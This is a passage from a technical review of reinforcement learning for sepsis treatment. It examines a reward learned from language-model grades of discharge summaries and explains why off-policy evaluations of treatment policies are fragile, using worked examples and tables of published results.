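The model agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. But the kappa for quality is inflated because every summary makes clear whether the patient died. Suppose 5% of patients have a score of 1, 10% a 2, 10% a 3, 40% a 4 and 35% a 5. A grader who knew only who had died, and gave every death a 2 and every survivor a 4, would reach a kappa of 0.73. The model clearly does better than that, but it still disagrees with a clinician on more than a quarter of summaries.

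This check shows that the model applies the definitions much as doctors do, but not that the definitions are right, since the clinicians had to use them too. The grades may also depend on how the prompt is worded. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports that minor changes in wording can make a model grade more strictly or shift the distribution of its scores. Tan and colleagues used settings that remove most random variation, but these don't remove the effect of wording. If a new prompt switched some patients between scores of 4 and 5, it would affect many pairs, because most patients have one of those two scores.

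### Does the reward track how patients did?

Tan and colleagues next compared patients' returns with their outcomes using Spearman correlation, which depends only on how patients rank and runs from −1 to 1. The learned reward had a correlation of 0.63 with the quality scores in the test set. The next table compares it with the hand-written rewards on other outcomes. Organ support-free days are days in the first week that a patient spends alive and without vasopressors, a ventilator or dialysis. Shock ends when a patient goes 12 hours without vasopressors with a mean pressure of at least 65 mmHg. The discharge score runs from 0, for death or hospice, to 7, for going home without further care.

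| Outcome | CN-PR | CN-PR without relevance | Survival only | SOFA and lactate | NEWS2 | CN-PR with shuffled scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support-free days | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.06 |
| Time to end of shock | −0.22 | −0.19 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| Death in hospital | −0.57 | −0.55 | −0.64 | −0.63 | −0.48 | 0.03 |
| Average fluid | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
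| Average vasopressor | −0.30 | −0.26 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Discharge score | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 | −0.02 |

The learned reward has the strongest correlation with every outcome except death. Its correlation of 0.59 with the discharge score is the most convincing result. A reward that records only who died reaches 0.41, so the improvement must come largely from differences between survivors. The language model's input for grading included where many patients went after hospital, but the reward network's input was limited to at most 72 hours of measurements and doses.

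The two rows for doses are weaker evidence. The dose is one of the network's inputs, so any penalty on high doses will produce a negative correlation with treatment, whether or not the penalty is medically sound. A reward equal to minus the vasopressor dose would have a nearly perfect correlation with the average dose but would be useless. The same problem affects support-free days and the time to the end of shock, because both count time on vasopressors as a bad outcome.

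For the last column, Tan and colleagues shuffled the quality scores among the patients before training. The correlations almost disappeared, so the learning procedure does not create them by itself. However, shuffling can't detect confounding by indication, because it breaks the link between scores and severity along with every other link.

Leaving out the relevance scores weakened every correlation in the table by 0.02 to 0.04. This is consistent with the scores helping, but the differences are small, and the table gives no confidence intervals for them.

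To test the reward elsewhere, Tan and colleagues trained a version in Boston on the measurements that both databases share, and applied it unchanged to the 4,404 Amsterdam patients. Its correlation with support-free days was 0.74, compared with 0.68 for the survival reward, and its correlation with the time to the end of shock was −0.36, compared with −0.27. This is good evidence that the reward is not specific to the habits of one hospital's note writers. But the relationship between severity and dose probably also holds in Amsterdam, so a reward that had learned it would transfer equally well.

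### Why a survival reward doesn't correlate perfectly with survival

The survival reward depends only on whether a patient died, but its correlation with death is only −0.64. If every survivor had the same return and every patient who died had its negative, the correlation would be −1. The returns must therefore vary within each group. Tan and colleagues don't explain why, but discounting would cause this variation because it shrinks the reward more for patients with longer trajectories.

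Once returns vary, even a perfect separation of deaths from survivors gives a much weaker correlation. Take ten patients, two of whom die, with ten different returns and the two deaths at the bottom. The ranking could not be better, yet the correlation is only −0.70. Death has just two values, and no ranking of ten different returns can match it exactly. In a large group where a share *p* of patients die, and no two returns are equal, the strongest possible correlation is

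√(3p(1 − p))

In MIMIC-IV, where 15.3% of patients died, the limit is 0.62. Patients with equal returns raise it a little, which would explain the 0.64. In Amsterdam, where 21.9% died, the limit is 0.72 and the survival reward reached −0.76. The SOFA and lactate reward is also at the limit. These rewards beat CN-PR on mortality because they include whether the patient died.

CN-PR's own −0.57 is surprisingly strong, at over 90% of the limit. If no returns are equal, it corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.96, meaning that about 96% of the time, a random survivor has a higher return than a random patient who died. The −0.69 in Amsterdam corresponds to 0.98. Such accuracy would be extraordinary for a network that receives at most three days of data and no information about the outcome. Perhaps the last recorded steps reveal the outcome, for instance because doctors have already withdrawn treatment.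 In any case, the reward seems to measure mostly how likely a patient is to die, and it could do that well without measuring how good the treatment was.

### The values in the prompt

Unlike a survival reward, CN-PR gives a much higher score to a patient who goes home than to one who leaves on a ventilator. It can also score some deaths differently from others, and there is a case for doing so. In *Timing and causes of death in septic shock*, Daviaud, Grimaldi and colleagues (2015) criticize most studies for reporting a crude death rate without separating early deaths from late ones.

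But the five definitions are a hand-written reward in another form, because someone had to decide which outcomes are worse than others, and some of those choices are debatable.

An abrupt death scores 1 and a prolonged one scores 2, so slowing down a death that will happen anyway can improve the grade. Many patients would disagree with that order. In *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, a survey of 810 patients aged 50 and over in Canadian family practices, the median importance of not having a prolonged death was 10 out of 10. The belief that life should be preserved had a median of 6, among the lowest. (More time with family also got a 10, so a slower death is not always worse.)

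The order makes more sense as a judgment of care, since a sudden death may be one that doctors could have prevented. But the prompt tells the model to focus on how abrupt the death was and not on "explicit preventability". Early death is also common in the sickest patients. Among 476 patients with septic shock in *Incidence, risk factors and impact on outcomes of secondary infection*, deaths peaked on the second day in intensive care. Clinicians can rate preventability directly. For *Prevalence, Underlying Causes, and Preventability of Sepsis-Associated Mortality*, they reviewed the records of 568 patients who had died in hospital or gone to a hospice, and rated how preventable each sepsis-associated death was on a six-point scale.

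That review counted discharge to a hospice together with death. CN-PR's prompt for the training labels assigns it a 3, one point above an expected death. But when Tan and colleagues evaluate outcomes with their discharge score, they give a hospice patient 0, the same as a patient who died. Training a program on the prompt's grades could therefore lead it to favor treatment that gets a dying patient out of hospital, even if the patient lives no longer.

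A score of 3 also covers survivors who will depend on a ventilator permanently. In *How do intensive care physicians wish to die?*, 75.7% of 296 intensive care physicians said they would refuse long-term ventilation if they had an incurable terminal illness. Someone who is not terminally ill might well choose it. The survey therefore suggests that the right ranking depends on the patient, which a single scale can't reflect, but it doesn't show that this ranking is wrong.

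The loss involves another judgment, because it treats every one-point difference alike. The margin is the same between an expected death and survival with severe damage as between partial and good recovery. Training may separate the first pair by more, but the formula does not require it.

The prompt is in plain English, so a doctor can read it and object to how it scores hospice patients, whereas few would notice what is wrong with a lactate coefficient of −2. It also makes some sensible allowances, such as lowering the score for new dependence on dialysis but not for dialysis that the patient needed before admission. Regrading the summaries under a different ranking would be fairly easy and would show how much the reward depends on these choices.

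### Grading with hindsight

The doctor who writes a discharge summary knows the patient's outcome, which is also available to the model that grades the summary. People judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly, an effect called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in 1988, and *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* is a preregistered replication of their work.

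Doctors show outcome bias too. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners rated diagnostic decisions in six written cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in the last sentence, which gave a good or a bad outcome. The average rating was 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. Ratings of 5 and below counted as insufficient, so the bad outcome moved the average most of the way to a fail. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, 191 clinicians, mostly emergency physicians, rated care in four cases. A bad outcome lowered the ratings in three of them. The exception was a case designed to show excellent care, which suggests that the bias is weaker when the right decision is obvious, as it seldom is in sepsis.

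CN-PR prompts the model to grade the "overall quality and success" of treatment, which combines the quality of care with the outcome. The grade is supposed to include the outcome, which is all a survival reward uses, but the doctor's knowledge of the outcome can also affect how the summary describes the care. A doctor writing after a death may dwell on fluids that were given too late, but may not mention the same delay if the patient recovers. The model then interprets the first summary as describing poor treatment. This probably matters most for the line between scores 1 and 2, which depends partly on whether the death seems to have had modifiable causes.

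### One grade for many decisions

The summary covers the whole hospital stay, but the reward covers at most 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. In the septic shock study in which deaths peaked on the second day, the median hospital stay was 12 days. A fall or a new infection on day nine can lower the grade, and the program will attribute the lower grade to doses from the first three days. The relevance score helps when unrelated problems dominate the summary, but it only reduces the patient's weight, and a relevance of 0.5 still leaves half of that weight.

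Even if the grade depended only on those 72 hours, it wouldn't show which of up to 18 decisions led to it. The loss depends only on the total reward. If A's return needs to be 4 points higher than B's, the extra 4 points could come from one excellent decision or from small differences at every step, and both would fit the pair equally well.

The network narrows this down by using one formula for all patients. A state that occurs often in good courses and seldom in bad ones will get a high reward. Unlike a survival reward, this gives the program feedback at every step. But the feedback is an average over patients who passed through similar states, so a bad decision that patients usually survive will look like a good one. Each stay also still provides only one independent grade.

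In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed hospital cases step by step, had AI systems make the decisions, and asked clinicians to rate each decision for possible harm. In 96 cardiology admissions from MIMIC-IV, 76.2% of the runs that ended with an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. A single grade at the end would have missed all of those decisions, though the figure for real doctors may be much lower, and a diagnosis is a narrower result than a recovery.

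Two studies suggest that language models are unreliable at grading each step of a patient's care. Xu and colleagues had a model divide 15 points among a patient's steps and concluded that it could recognize abnormal measurements but could not work out which decisions had mattered. Chen and colleagues took more care to prevent hindsight. They told their model to judge each decision only on the evidence available at the time, to accept any defensible alternative, and not to treat a missed diagnosis as an error before the evidence supported it. The model still rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians. Its agreement with them was lower on harm (kappa 0.21) than on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable (kappa 0.54).

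Ten of the clinicians rated the same 50 errors, and they also agreed poorly, with a kappa of only 0.16 for serious harm. These kappas are not directly comparable with the weighted ones for CN-PR, but the difference is large enough to suggest that people and models agree far better about how a patient did than about which decision was to blame. Asking only for an overall grade was therefore reasonable, but it means that no one has judged the individual steps, and the rewards for them are based on correlations.

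As with rewards inferred from doctors' decisions, trajectory length matters here. Only pairs of trajectories with different lengths, and the penalty on large rewards, determine whether an extra step raises or lowers the total reward. Survivors in MIMIC-IV had a median of 58 hours in intensive care, compared with 97 hours for patients who died, so a network could fit some pairs by making every step slightly negative. That can't fully explain how the network fits the pairs, because the average reward per step also rises with the quality score. But slightly negative steps could still make the policy mildly favor short trajectories, however they end.

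### High doses or sick patients

Tan and colleagues examined how the reward changes with the dose when the patient's state stays the same. For patients with a SOFA score below 5, higher doses of both fluid and vasopressor lowered the reward. For those with a score above 15, moderate treatment had a higher reward than minimal treatment. These patterns are clinically plausible, as they note, because patients with little organ failure rarely need much of either treatment.

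Confounding by indication could produce the same pattern in the mild patients if those who got high doses were sicker than their charts showed. Pairing doesn't prevent this, because it matches patients by the difference in their scores, not by how sick they were on arrival. The prompt adjusts for baseline illness in places, as with dialysis, but the scores are meant to measure the absolute quality of the outcome.

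The highest of the five vasopressor dose levels begins at about 0.17 µg per kg per minute, and any norepinephrine dose above 0.1 adds 4 points to SOFA. A patient already on the highest level can therefore have a SOFA score below 5 only if every other organ system scores zero. Such patients must be very rare, apart from those who have just started the drug. The reward for the highest dose level at a SOFA score below 5 is therefore mostly extrapolation, and its plausible appearance is weak evidence about the records.

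Tien and colleagues found that a learned reward is more likely to rely on the wrong features when some inputs are irrelevant, preferences are noisy, or information about the state is missing. All three conditions apply here. The state has 48 variables, clinicians often differ by a point on the grade, and the data omit some of the doctor's reasons for choosing the dose. Some of the penalty on high doses may still be right, but the checks on the reward cannot show how much, because a reward based only on severity would pass most of them.

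### What doctors write about whom

Summaries also reflect how doctors feel about their patients. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* compiled more than 77,000 intensive care notes from MIMIC-III, some with stigmatizing language and some without, to study how models could detect such language. MIMIC-III comes from the same hospital as CN-PR's summaries. The researchers were particularly concerned about patients with addictions.

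The language in clinical notes also varies with the patient's race. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation*, a review, describes a study in which physicians' notes about Black patients had up to 50% higher odds of containing stigmatizing language or wording that cast doubt on what the patient had said. In *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, Black patients had higher odds of stigmatizing language but also 19% higher odds of language about respecting their preferences.

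These studies concern other kinds of notes, and none tests whether the wording changes a quality score. A hostile description might make a model rate the same recovery as a 4 instead of a 5. Unequal facts in the summary could also change the score, for example if a patient goes to a nursing facility because there is nobody at home to help. The prompt warns the model not to rely on the destination alone, which should limit that effect.

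Race is not among the reward network's inputs, so the network cannot penalize it directly. It could still give lower rewards to measurements that are more common in patients whose doctors described them in stigmatizing language. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may inherit biases from the notes or the model, but they don't compare grades between groups of patients. A simple test would be to remove the stigmatizing phrases, grade the summaries again and count how many grades change. Tools for finding such phrases exist. A small language model trained for this purpose classified 97.2% of the MIMIC-III test notes correctly.

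### Other uses of clinical notes

Most related work from 2025 and 2026 uses text to describe the patient but does not change the reward. MORE-CLEAR (Lim and colleagues, 2025) adds clinical notes to the state for sepsis treatment. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) takes the same approach and removes text that is repeated in the notes from one day to the next. Pei and colleagues have a language model propose treatments from a written description of the patient, but their reward still depends on the final outcome.

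Putting notes in the state means the system needs up-to-date notes at the bedside, whereas CN-PR needs them only for training. But notes in the state could help with the problem that CN-PR does not solve. If a doctor writes that a patient looks worse than the measurements indicate, a program that reads the note can compare that patient with others who looked equally ill. The two approaches can be combined, and a reward network that also received early notes might be less likely to attribute poor outcomes to the dose.

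Tan and colleagues suggest learning a reward that changes over time from the notes that doctors write during the stay. A progress note from the second day covers a few decisions instead of the whole admission, and its author doesn't yet know whether the patient will live. Grades based on such notes would suffer less from hindsight and would make it easier to tell which day went wrong. They would also bring back some of the weakness of a blood pressure target, because treatment that makes a patient look better on the second day can do harm on the tenth.

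## Why policies trained on different rewards are hard to compare

A reward learned from discharge summaries is useful only if it leads to better treatment than a simpler reward would. This is hard to test because off-policy evaluation estimates a sum of rewards, so researchers have to choose a reward before they can evaluate a program. In the invented blood pressure example, a program trained on survival gives the low dose, while a program trained on survival plus a bonus of 30 gives the high dose. The first program scores higher if only survival counts (69.3 to 59.4), and the second scores higher if the bonus counts too (86.4 to 84.3). Each program would score higher under its own reward even if that reward were terrible for patients.

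The returns are also in different units, so a gain of two points means something different under each reward. Luo and colleagues calculated the average return of the same doctors treating the same test patients under three rewards. It was 61.54 with a reward of ±100 for survival, 9.47 with the SOFA and lactate reward, and −4.39 with the NEWS2 reward.

Tan and colleagues therefore call direct comparisons across rewards "ill-posed". That is true if each policy is scored with its own reward, but researchers can also score every policy with one common reward, as Xu and colleagues did for medR. This puts the policies on one scale, but it favors the policy trained on the reward most similar to the common one. If the common reward is survival, for example, a policy gets no credit for leaving survivors in better health. The scores are also estimates, which are often unreliable for policies that depart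 from doctors' practice.

### Too few matching patients

Importance sampling relies on patients whose recorded treatment matches the new policy. Suppose researchers have records of ten patients with three decisions each, and the policy always gives the same treatment in a given state.

| Patients | Match with the policy | Weight of each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | At least one treatment differs | 0 |
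| 4 | All match, and doctors choose these treatments 80% of the time | 1 / 0.8³ ≈ 2 |
| 1 | All match, but doctors choose these treatments 25% of the time | 1 / 0.25³ = 64 |

The effective sample size, by the formula that Prasad and colleagues used, is 72² / 4,112, or about 1.3 patients. Suppose three of the four patients with a weight of 2 survived, and the reward is ±100 without discounting. The policy's estimated value is then 94 if the patient with a weight of 64 also survived, and −83 if that patient died. The large weight is correct in principle, because this patient represents many others who would get the rare treatments under the new policy, but one patient's outcome cannot show how the others would have done.

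Real evaluations can be about as fragile. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, learned a sepsis policy from MIMIC-III and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them received the recommended treatment at every step. Those patients' trajectories averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group, because a short stay offers fewer chances for a mismatch. The evaluation therefore relied on a few unusual patients. Even a policy that always gave the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients at every step.

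A shorter task can still leave a small effective sample. The stroke policies that Rhee studied involved only two decisions, but the effective sample was 0.21% of 44,894 patients, or about 94. Doctors gave the most common treatment 35 times as often as the rarest, so if a policy favored a rare treatment, few patients had received the care it recommended.

Pei and colleagues had a language model propose sepsis treatments and a separate network choose among them. They estimated that the resulting policy outperformed doctors by 0.214, on a scale where death scores −1 and survival 1. But the effective sample size for this estimate was only 1.9, out of 500 patients, and one patient had two thirds of the total weight. Even a network trained only to imitate doctors had an effective sample size of 2.5, because small differences from the doctors' policy multiply over many steps.

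Their doubly robust estimator also used fitted Q-values, so it did not depend entirely on those few patients. But it valued a random policy at −1.50, which is impossible on this scale, while fitted Q-evaluation alone gave +0.40. At a second hospital, they blended the policies with the doctors' own until the effective sample reached at least ten patients in a validation group. The estimated gain there was 0.058, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.043 to 0.172. A blended policy would be expected to show a smaller gain, and the hospitals also differ, but the larger estimate from the first hospital had almost no matching patients behind it.

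Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't need matching patients, but it does fit a second set of Q-values, and skipping that step is risky. Across about 450 training runs, when Rhee took a policy's value directly from the network that had learned it, the estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

### Ten policies under three rewards

Luo and colleagues tested how far the choice of reward and evaluation method can change the result. They compared ten policies on nine measures in 13 groups of MIMIC-III patients, using three rewards and five random seeds, for 17,550 evaluations in total. The groups were the whole test set and 12 subsets defined by how quickly NEWS2 changed and how much it fluctuated. Five of the measures estimated a policy's value, and the other four measured how closely the policy matched doctors' treatments.

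Five of the policies were naive, meaning they ignored the patient's condition. The others were a network that imitated doctors and four kinds of Q-learning, which the researchers trained separately for each reward. The table gives the values from weighted importance sampling on the whole test set.

| Policy | Survival | SOFA and lactate | NEWS2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors' recorded return | 61.54 | 9.47 | −4.39 |
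| No treatment | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 |
| Highest dose of both | −89.05 | −12.25 | −4.62 |
| Alternating between none and highest | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 |
| Random, all treatments equally likely | 86.80 | 16.26 | −3.84 |
| Random, in the doctors' proportions | 86.87 | **16.43** | **−3.78** |
| Imitation of doctors | 86.66 | 15.49 | −4.22 |
| Deep Q-learning | 87.62 | 12.41 | −3.79 |
| Conservative Q-learning | **89.37** | 13.84 | −4.10 |
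| Implicit Q-learning | 84.29 | 10.24 | −5.83 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 |

Two of the policies picked treatments at random. One or the other scored best under two of the three rewards, and both scored higher than the doctors under all three. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the estimates are unreliable, since doctors should outperform a policy that ignores the patient.

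Four quite different policies have a value of exactly 84.29 under the survival reward, which is the return of one survivor with an 18-step trajectory. This is evidently because a single patient, or a few with the same return, had nearly all the weight. Three of those policies also tie under the other two rewards, which suggests that the same patient or patients determined those values too. The AI Clinician's reported value of 84.5 was suspiciously close to 84.29.

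The ranking of the trained policies changed with the reward. Conservative Q-learning ranked first under survival, deep Q-learning under NEWS2, and plain imitation under SOFA and lactate. Because the reward changed in both training and scoring, these rankings mix the effects of the two. The no-treatment policy is the same under every reward, so only the scoring can change how it compares with the doctors. It scored higher than the doctors under two rewards and lower under NEWS2. However, each value is based on so few patients that this reversal may be due to chance rather than a real difference between the rewards.

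The results for subsets of patients were stranger. Among patients who were improving slowly and steadily, the doctors' return under the survival reward was 67.49, but the policy that imitated those doctors had an estimated value of −83.9, which would mean that nearly all of these patients would die under it.

Doubly robust estimates did not solve the problem. Under the survival reward, the estimates for all ten policies fell between −0.95 and −0.35, on a scale from −100 to 100. Luo and colleagues attribute this to errors in both the estimate of the doctors' policy and the fitted values. They also recalibrated the model of the doctors' choices, but some naive policies still beat the doctors under every reward.

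Each Q-learning policy was a single linear layer, so the study provides little evidence about which kind of Q-learning is best. The evidence that these estimates cannot rank rewards is much stronger.

### Distance from the doctors' doses

A common alternative is to check whether patients did better when their treatment happened to match the policy's recommendations. The outcome can be anything in the records, so it need not depend on the training reward, and no patient has a weight of zero. Komorowski and colleagues plotted mortality this way for the AI Clinician. Xu and colleagues included similar plots in *medDreamer*, split by SOFA score. *DeepEN* (2025), a study of tube feeding in intensive care, also has similar plots.

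Tan and colleagues turned the plot into a regression. At each step they measure the distance between the policy's treatment and the doctor's, in dose levels:

d = √[(difference in fluid level)² + (difference in vasopressor level)²]

They average this over the patient's trajectory, standardise it, and fit

Y = β₀ + β₁d + adjustments

where Y is the outcome. If Y is death and β₁ is positive, patients died more often when their doctors departed from the policy, which seems to favor the policy.

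An invented example of 1,000 patients and one drug with five dose levels shows what can go wrong. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often. The random policy is equally likely to choose any level, so the table gives its average distance over all five, which for an untreated patient is (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 5 = 2.0.

| Level given by doctors | Patients | Died | Distance from "never treat" | Distance from "always highest" | Distance from random |
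| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 600 | 8% | 0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 120 | 15% | 1 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 120 | 20% | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 80 | 30% | 3 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 80 | 45% | 4 | 0 | 2.0 |

For a policy that never treats, the distance is the dose the patient received. It averaged 1.88 levels for patients who died and 0.75 for survivors, so the policy looks excellent. A policy that always gives the highest dose looks terrible, with average distances of 2.12 for patients who died and 3.25 for survivors, and neither result depends on whether the drug works.

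The random policy looks slightly harmful because survivors are further from it on average (1.80) than patients who died (1.70). This difference arises because untreated patients are as far from the policy as those on the highest dose, but there are many more untreated patients and most of them survive.

Changing the units reverses that result. Luo and colleagues list the median vasopressor dose at the five levels as 0, 0.044, 0.15, 0.301 and 0.9 µg per kg per minute. In these units, the random policy's dose differs on average by 0.28 µg from an untreated patient's and by 0.62 µg from that of a patient on the highest dose. The average difference is now larger for patients who died (0.35 µg) than for survivors (0.29 µg), so the same random policy looks beneficial.

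Gottesman and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They plotted mortality against the difference between recommended and given doses, and got a U-shaped curve with the fewest deaths where the two agreed. They then drew the same plot for a random policy and for one that never treats. All three curves were U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. They traced this to the dose levels. Because a few patients get very large doses, the lower levels are all close to zero on the plot. A policy that never recommends the top level therefore looks almost the same as one that recommends nothing. Levels of equal width would avoid this, but then nearly all patients would fall into the lowest ones. Gottesman and colleagues advise against using such plots.

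Tan and colleagues adjust for age, SOFA, prior illness, lactate, ventilation and the shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure). This should remove some of the bias, but these variables are measured at baseline, and clinicians also adjust doses in response to what happens later. A patient who arrives in fair condition and collapses on the second day will get doses much higher than any low-dose policy would recommend, and will also be more likely to die.

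They also include a random policy as a check. The distance from this policy, measured in levels, depends only weakly on the dose, so it should show little association with outcomes even if confounding is severe. A policy that never treats would be a much better control, but they don't include one. It would be especially informative when the outcome is the amount of treatment, because with one drug the distance from "never treat" equals the average dose and the association would be perfect.

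### Simulated patients

An accurate simulator would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could run every policy on the same simulated patients and count deaths or days on a ventilator, without needing matching real patients. In *Towards Effective Patient Simulators*, Liventsev, Härmä and Petković (2021) describe a simulator for type 1 diabetes whose equations were written by clinical experts and checked against data from 32 people. Sepsis researchers have mostly fitted simulators to hospital records instead.

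One of these, GYMIC, used a neural network trained on MIMIC to predict how a patient's 46 measurements would respond to each of 25 treatments. Liventsev and colleagues report that its developers found "extreme overfitting". Some treatments appeared only a few times in the records, always with good outcomes, so in the simulator they became "silver bullets" that guaranteed recovery. The AI Clinician's recommendation of a large dose of fluid had the same flaw, because it was based on six survivors. If a policy learns such an error from the records, the error will look correct in a simulator fitted to the same records.

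Testing the simulator on new patients from the same hospital is only a limited safeguard, because those patients also mostly received common treatments. GYMIC's developers proposed a penalty for high doses. Liventsev and colleagues consider the penalty necessary but call it a form of confirmation bias, because it builds the designers' view of good treatment into the simulator.

They argue that a biased simulator can still be a good benchmark for algorithms, because its developers know which treatment it favors and can check whether an algorithm finds it. This check tests how well an algorithm maximizes a given reward, but not whether the reward is good for patients.

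### Checks that help

The easiest check is to run the whole evaluation on policies that nobody would use. A no-treatment policy helps detect confounding by indication, and a random policy helps detect importance weights concentrated on a few patients. If either scores higher than the doctors, a learned policy's higher score is very weak evidence that it would treat patients better. Zhao recommends simple baselines like these, along with several estimators, confidence intervals and the effective sample size.

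Researchers can also use the effective sample size to choose between policies. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) keeps a policy as a candidate only if no other policy has both a higher estimated value and a larger effective sample size. This discourages picking a policy whose high estimated value comes from two or three patients, but it also favors policies that stay close to current practice.

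Comparing rewards also requires repeated training. Gottesman and colleagues learned a sepsis policy after sorting patients' measurements into 100 clusters, then repeated the procedure from four other random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments, although the data and the reward were the same. Two policies trained on different rewards could therefore disagree on most treatments even if the change in reward had no effect. A fair test would involve training several policies on each reward and checking whether policies trained on different rewards differ more than policies trained on the same one.

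Zhao adds that testing other definitions of the reward should be a main analysis. If small changes in the reward lead to very different policies, the results show a problem with the reward and don't establish which policy is best.

Policies trained on different rewards are easier to compare when they are judged on the same outcomes, and on more than one. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) compares two policies for sedatives and painkillers. Patients reported less pain when doctors agreed more with either policy. But closer agreement was associated with higher mortality up to 30 days after discharge for one policy and lower mortality for the other. Looking only at pain would have hidden this difference. The researchers also checked whether agreement was related to patients' prior illnesses, which helps to show whether doctors and policies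 just agreed more often about healthier people.

None of these statistics shows whether a particular recommendation makes medical sense. Ji and colleagues developed trajectory inspection to check this. They examined the AI Clinician's rarest recommendations and patients whose simulated outcomes were much better than their real ones. For each case, they simulated five courses of up to 20 steps. In two of the five simulations for the woman recovering from bypass surgery, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving a large vasopressor dose. Her real blood pressure had risen in the step after her doctors gave the drug, but it barely changed in the simulations. The dose apparently looked beneficial in the model for some reason other than its effect on blood pressure.

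Inspection can also uncover faults in the data. One record had a gap of 20 hours between two steps that should have been four hours apart. Luo and colleagues removed patients with such gaps because the original procedure treated the steps as consecutive.

Ji and colleagues deliberately picked extreme cases, so their method can reveal a fault but not how common it is or which of two rewards is better. To find out, doctors could review a random sample of patients and compare the policies' recommendations without knowing which reward each policy was trained on. They might still prefer the recommendations closest to their usual practice, even where that practice is wrong.

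## What learned rewards change in intensive care treatment

Doctors who review a policy's doses need some idea of what good doses look like. At a minimum, a sensible policy gives sicker patients more treatment, responds to low blood pressure and avoids drugs that patients don't need. It should also follow clinical guidelines where they are firm.

Sepsis guidelines give firm advice on fewer points than one might expect. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which publishes the main international guidelines, "recommends" a treatment when its panel is confident in the advice and "suggests" it when the panel is less confident.

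| Question | Advice | Strength | Certainty of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood pressure target in septic shock | Mean pressure of 65 mmHg, not higher | Recommended | Moderate |
| Target for patients aged 65 and over | 60 to 65 mmHg | Suggested | Low |
| First vasopressor | Norepinephrine, not dopamine | Recommended | High |
| Fluid in the first 3 hours | At least 30 mL per kg | Suggested | Low |
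| Fluid after that | Either a liberal or a restrictive strategy | Suggested | Low |
| Norepinephrine dose keeps rising | Add vasopressin | Suggested | Moderate |

Most choices in the standard sepsis task fall under the suggestions, and some of the advice can't be tested in this task. The task converts every vasopressor into an equivalent dose of norepinephrine, so a policy can't choose which drug to give first. The early fluid target is 2,400 mL for a patient who weighs 80 kg, but the highest fluid level covers everything above about 520 mL in four hours, so a policy that picks this level might be giving enough fluid or far too little. The blood pressure target is therefore the main firm standard for judging these policies.

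### One algorithm and four rewards

Tan and colleagues trained four policies on the same MIMIC-IV patients, with the same network and settings, and varied only the reward. One policy used CN-PR, the reward learned from discharge summaries, and the other three used hand-written rewards. A fifth policy picked doses at random.

The table shows how each outcome changes when the distance between the doctors' doses and the policy's grows by one standard deviation. A policy looks good if patients did worse when their doctors' doses were further from the policy's.

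| Outcome | CN-PR | SOFA and lactate | Survival only | NEWS2 | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death in hospital (log odds) | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Organ support-free days | −0.84 | −0.64 | −0.62 | −0.49 | +0.21 |
| Hours until shock ends | 7.79 | 5.35 | 5.12 | 6.46 | −4.17 |
| Discharge score | −0.47 | −0.38 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.06 |
| Fluid per step (mL) | 60.7 | 16.8 | 17.8 | 32.0 | 14.5 |
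| Vasopressor per step (µg) | 4.86 | 3.80 | 3.57 | 1.83 | 0.90 |

The learned reward makes no visible difference to the results for death. The coefficients of 0.48 and 0.50 correspond to about 62% and 65% higher odds of death per standard deviation, and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

CN-PR differs clearly from the survival reward and the reward based on SOFA and lactate on support-free days, time to the end of shock, and fluid, and the intervals don't overlap. The difference in fluid is the largest. CN-PR's 60.7 mL per step adds up to about 1.1 liters over 18 steps, compared with 0.3 liters for the survival reward.

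Tan and colleagues conclude that their policy achieves favorable outcomes with less treatment. They also argue that frequent feedback alone can't explain the result, because NEWS2 also gives feedback at every step and did worse. The NEWS2 policy did do worse overall, but like the CN-PR policy, it did better than the survival policy on fluid and time to the end of shock, so some of CN-PR's advantage on those two outcomes might come from having a reward at every step.

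### Outcomes that include the dose

Most of these outcomes are problematic because they depend directly on the doses doctors gave. Support-free days and the time to the end of shock both count time on vasopressors as a bad outcome, and the last two rows of the table are the doses themselves.

If a policy never recommends vasopressors, and one patient gets a vasopressor for the first 8 hours while another gets the same dose for the first 48, the second patient's treatment is six times as far from the policy. Shock can't end before hour 8 for the first patient or hour 48 for the second. Over seven days, the first patient can have at most 6.7 support-free days and the second at most 5.0. The policy looks good on these measures even if the longer treatment saved the second patient's life.

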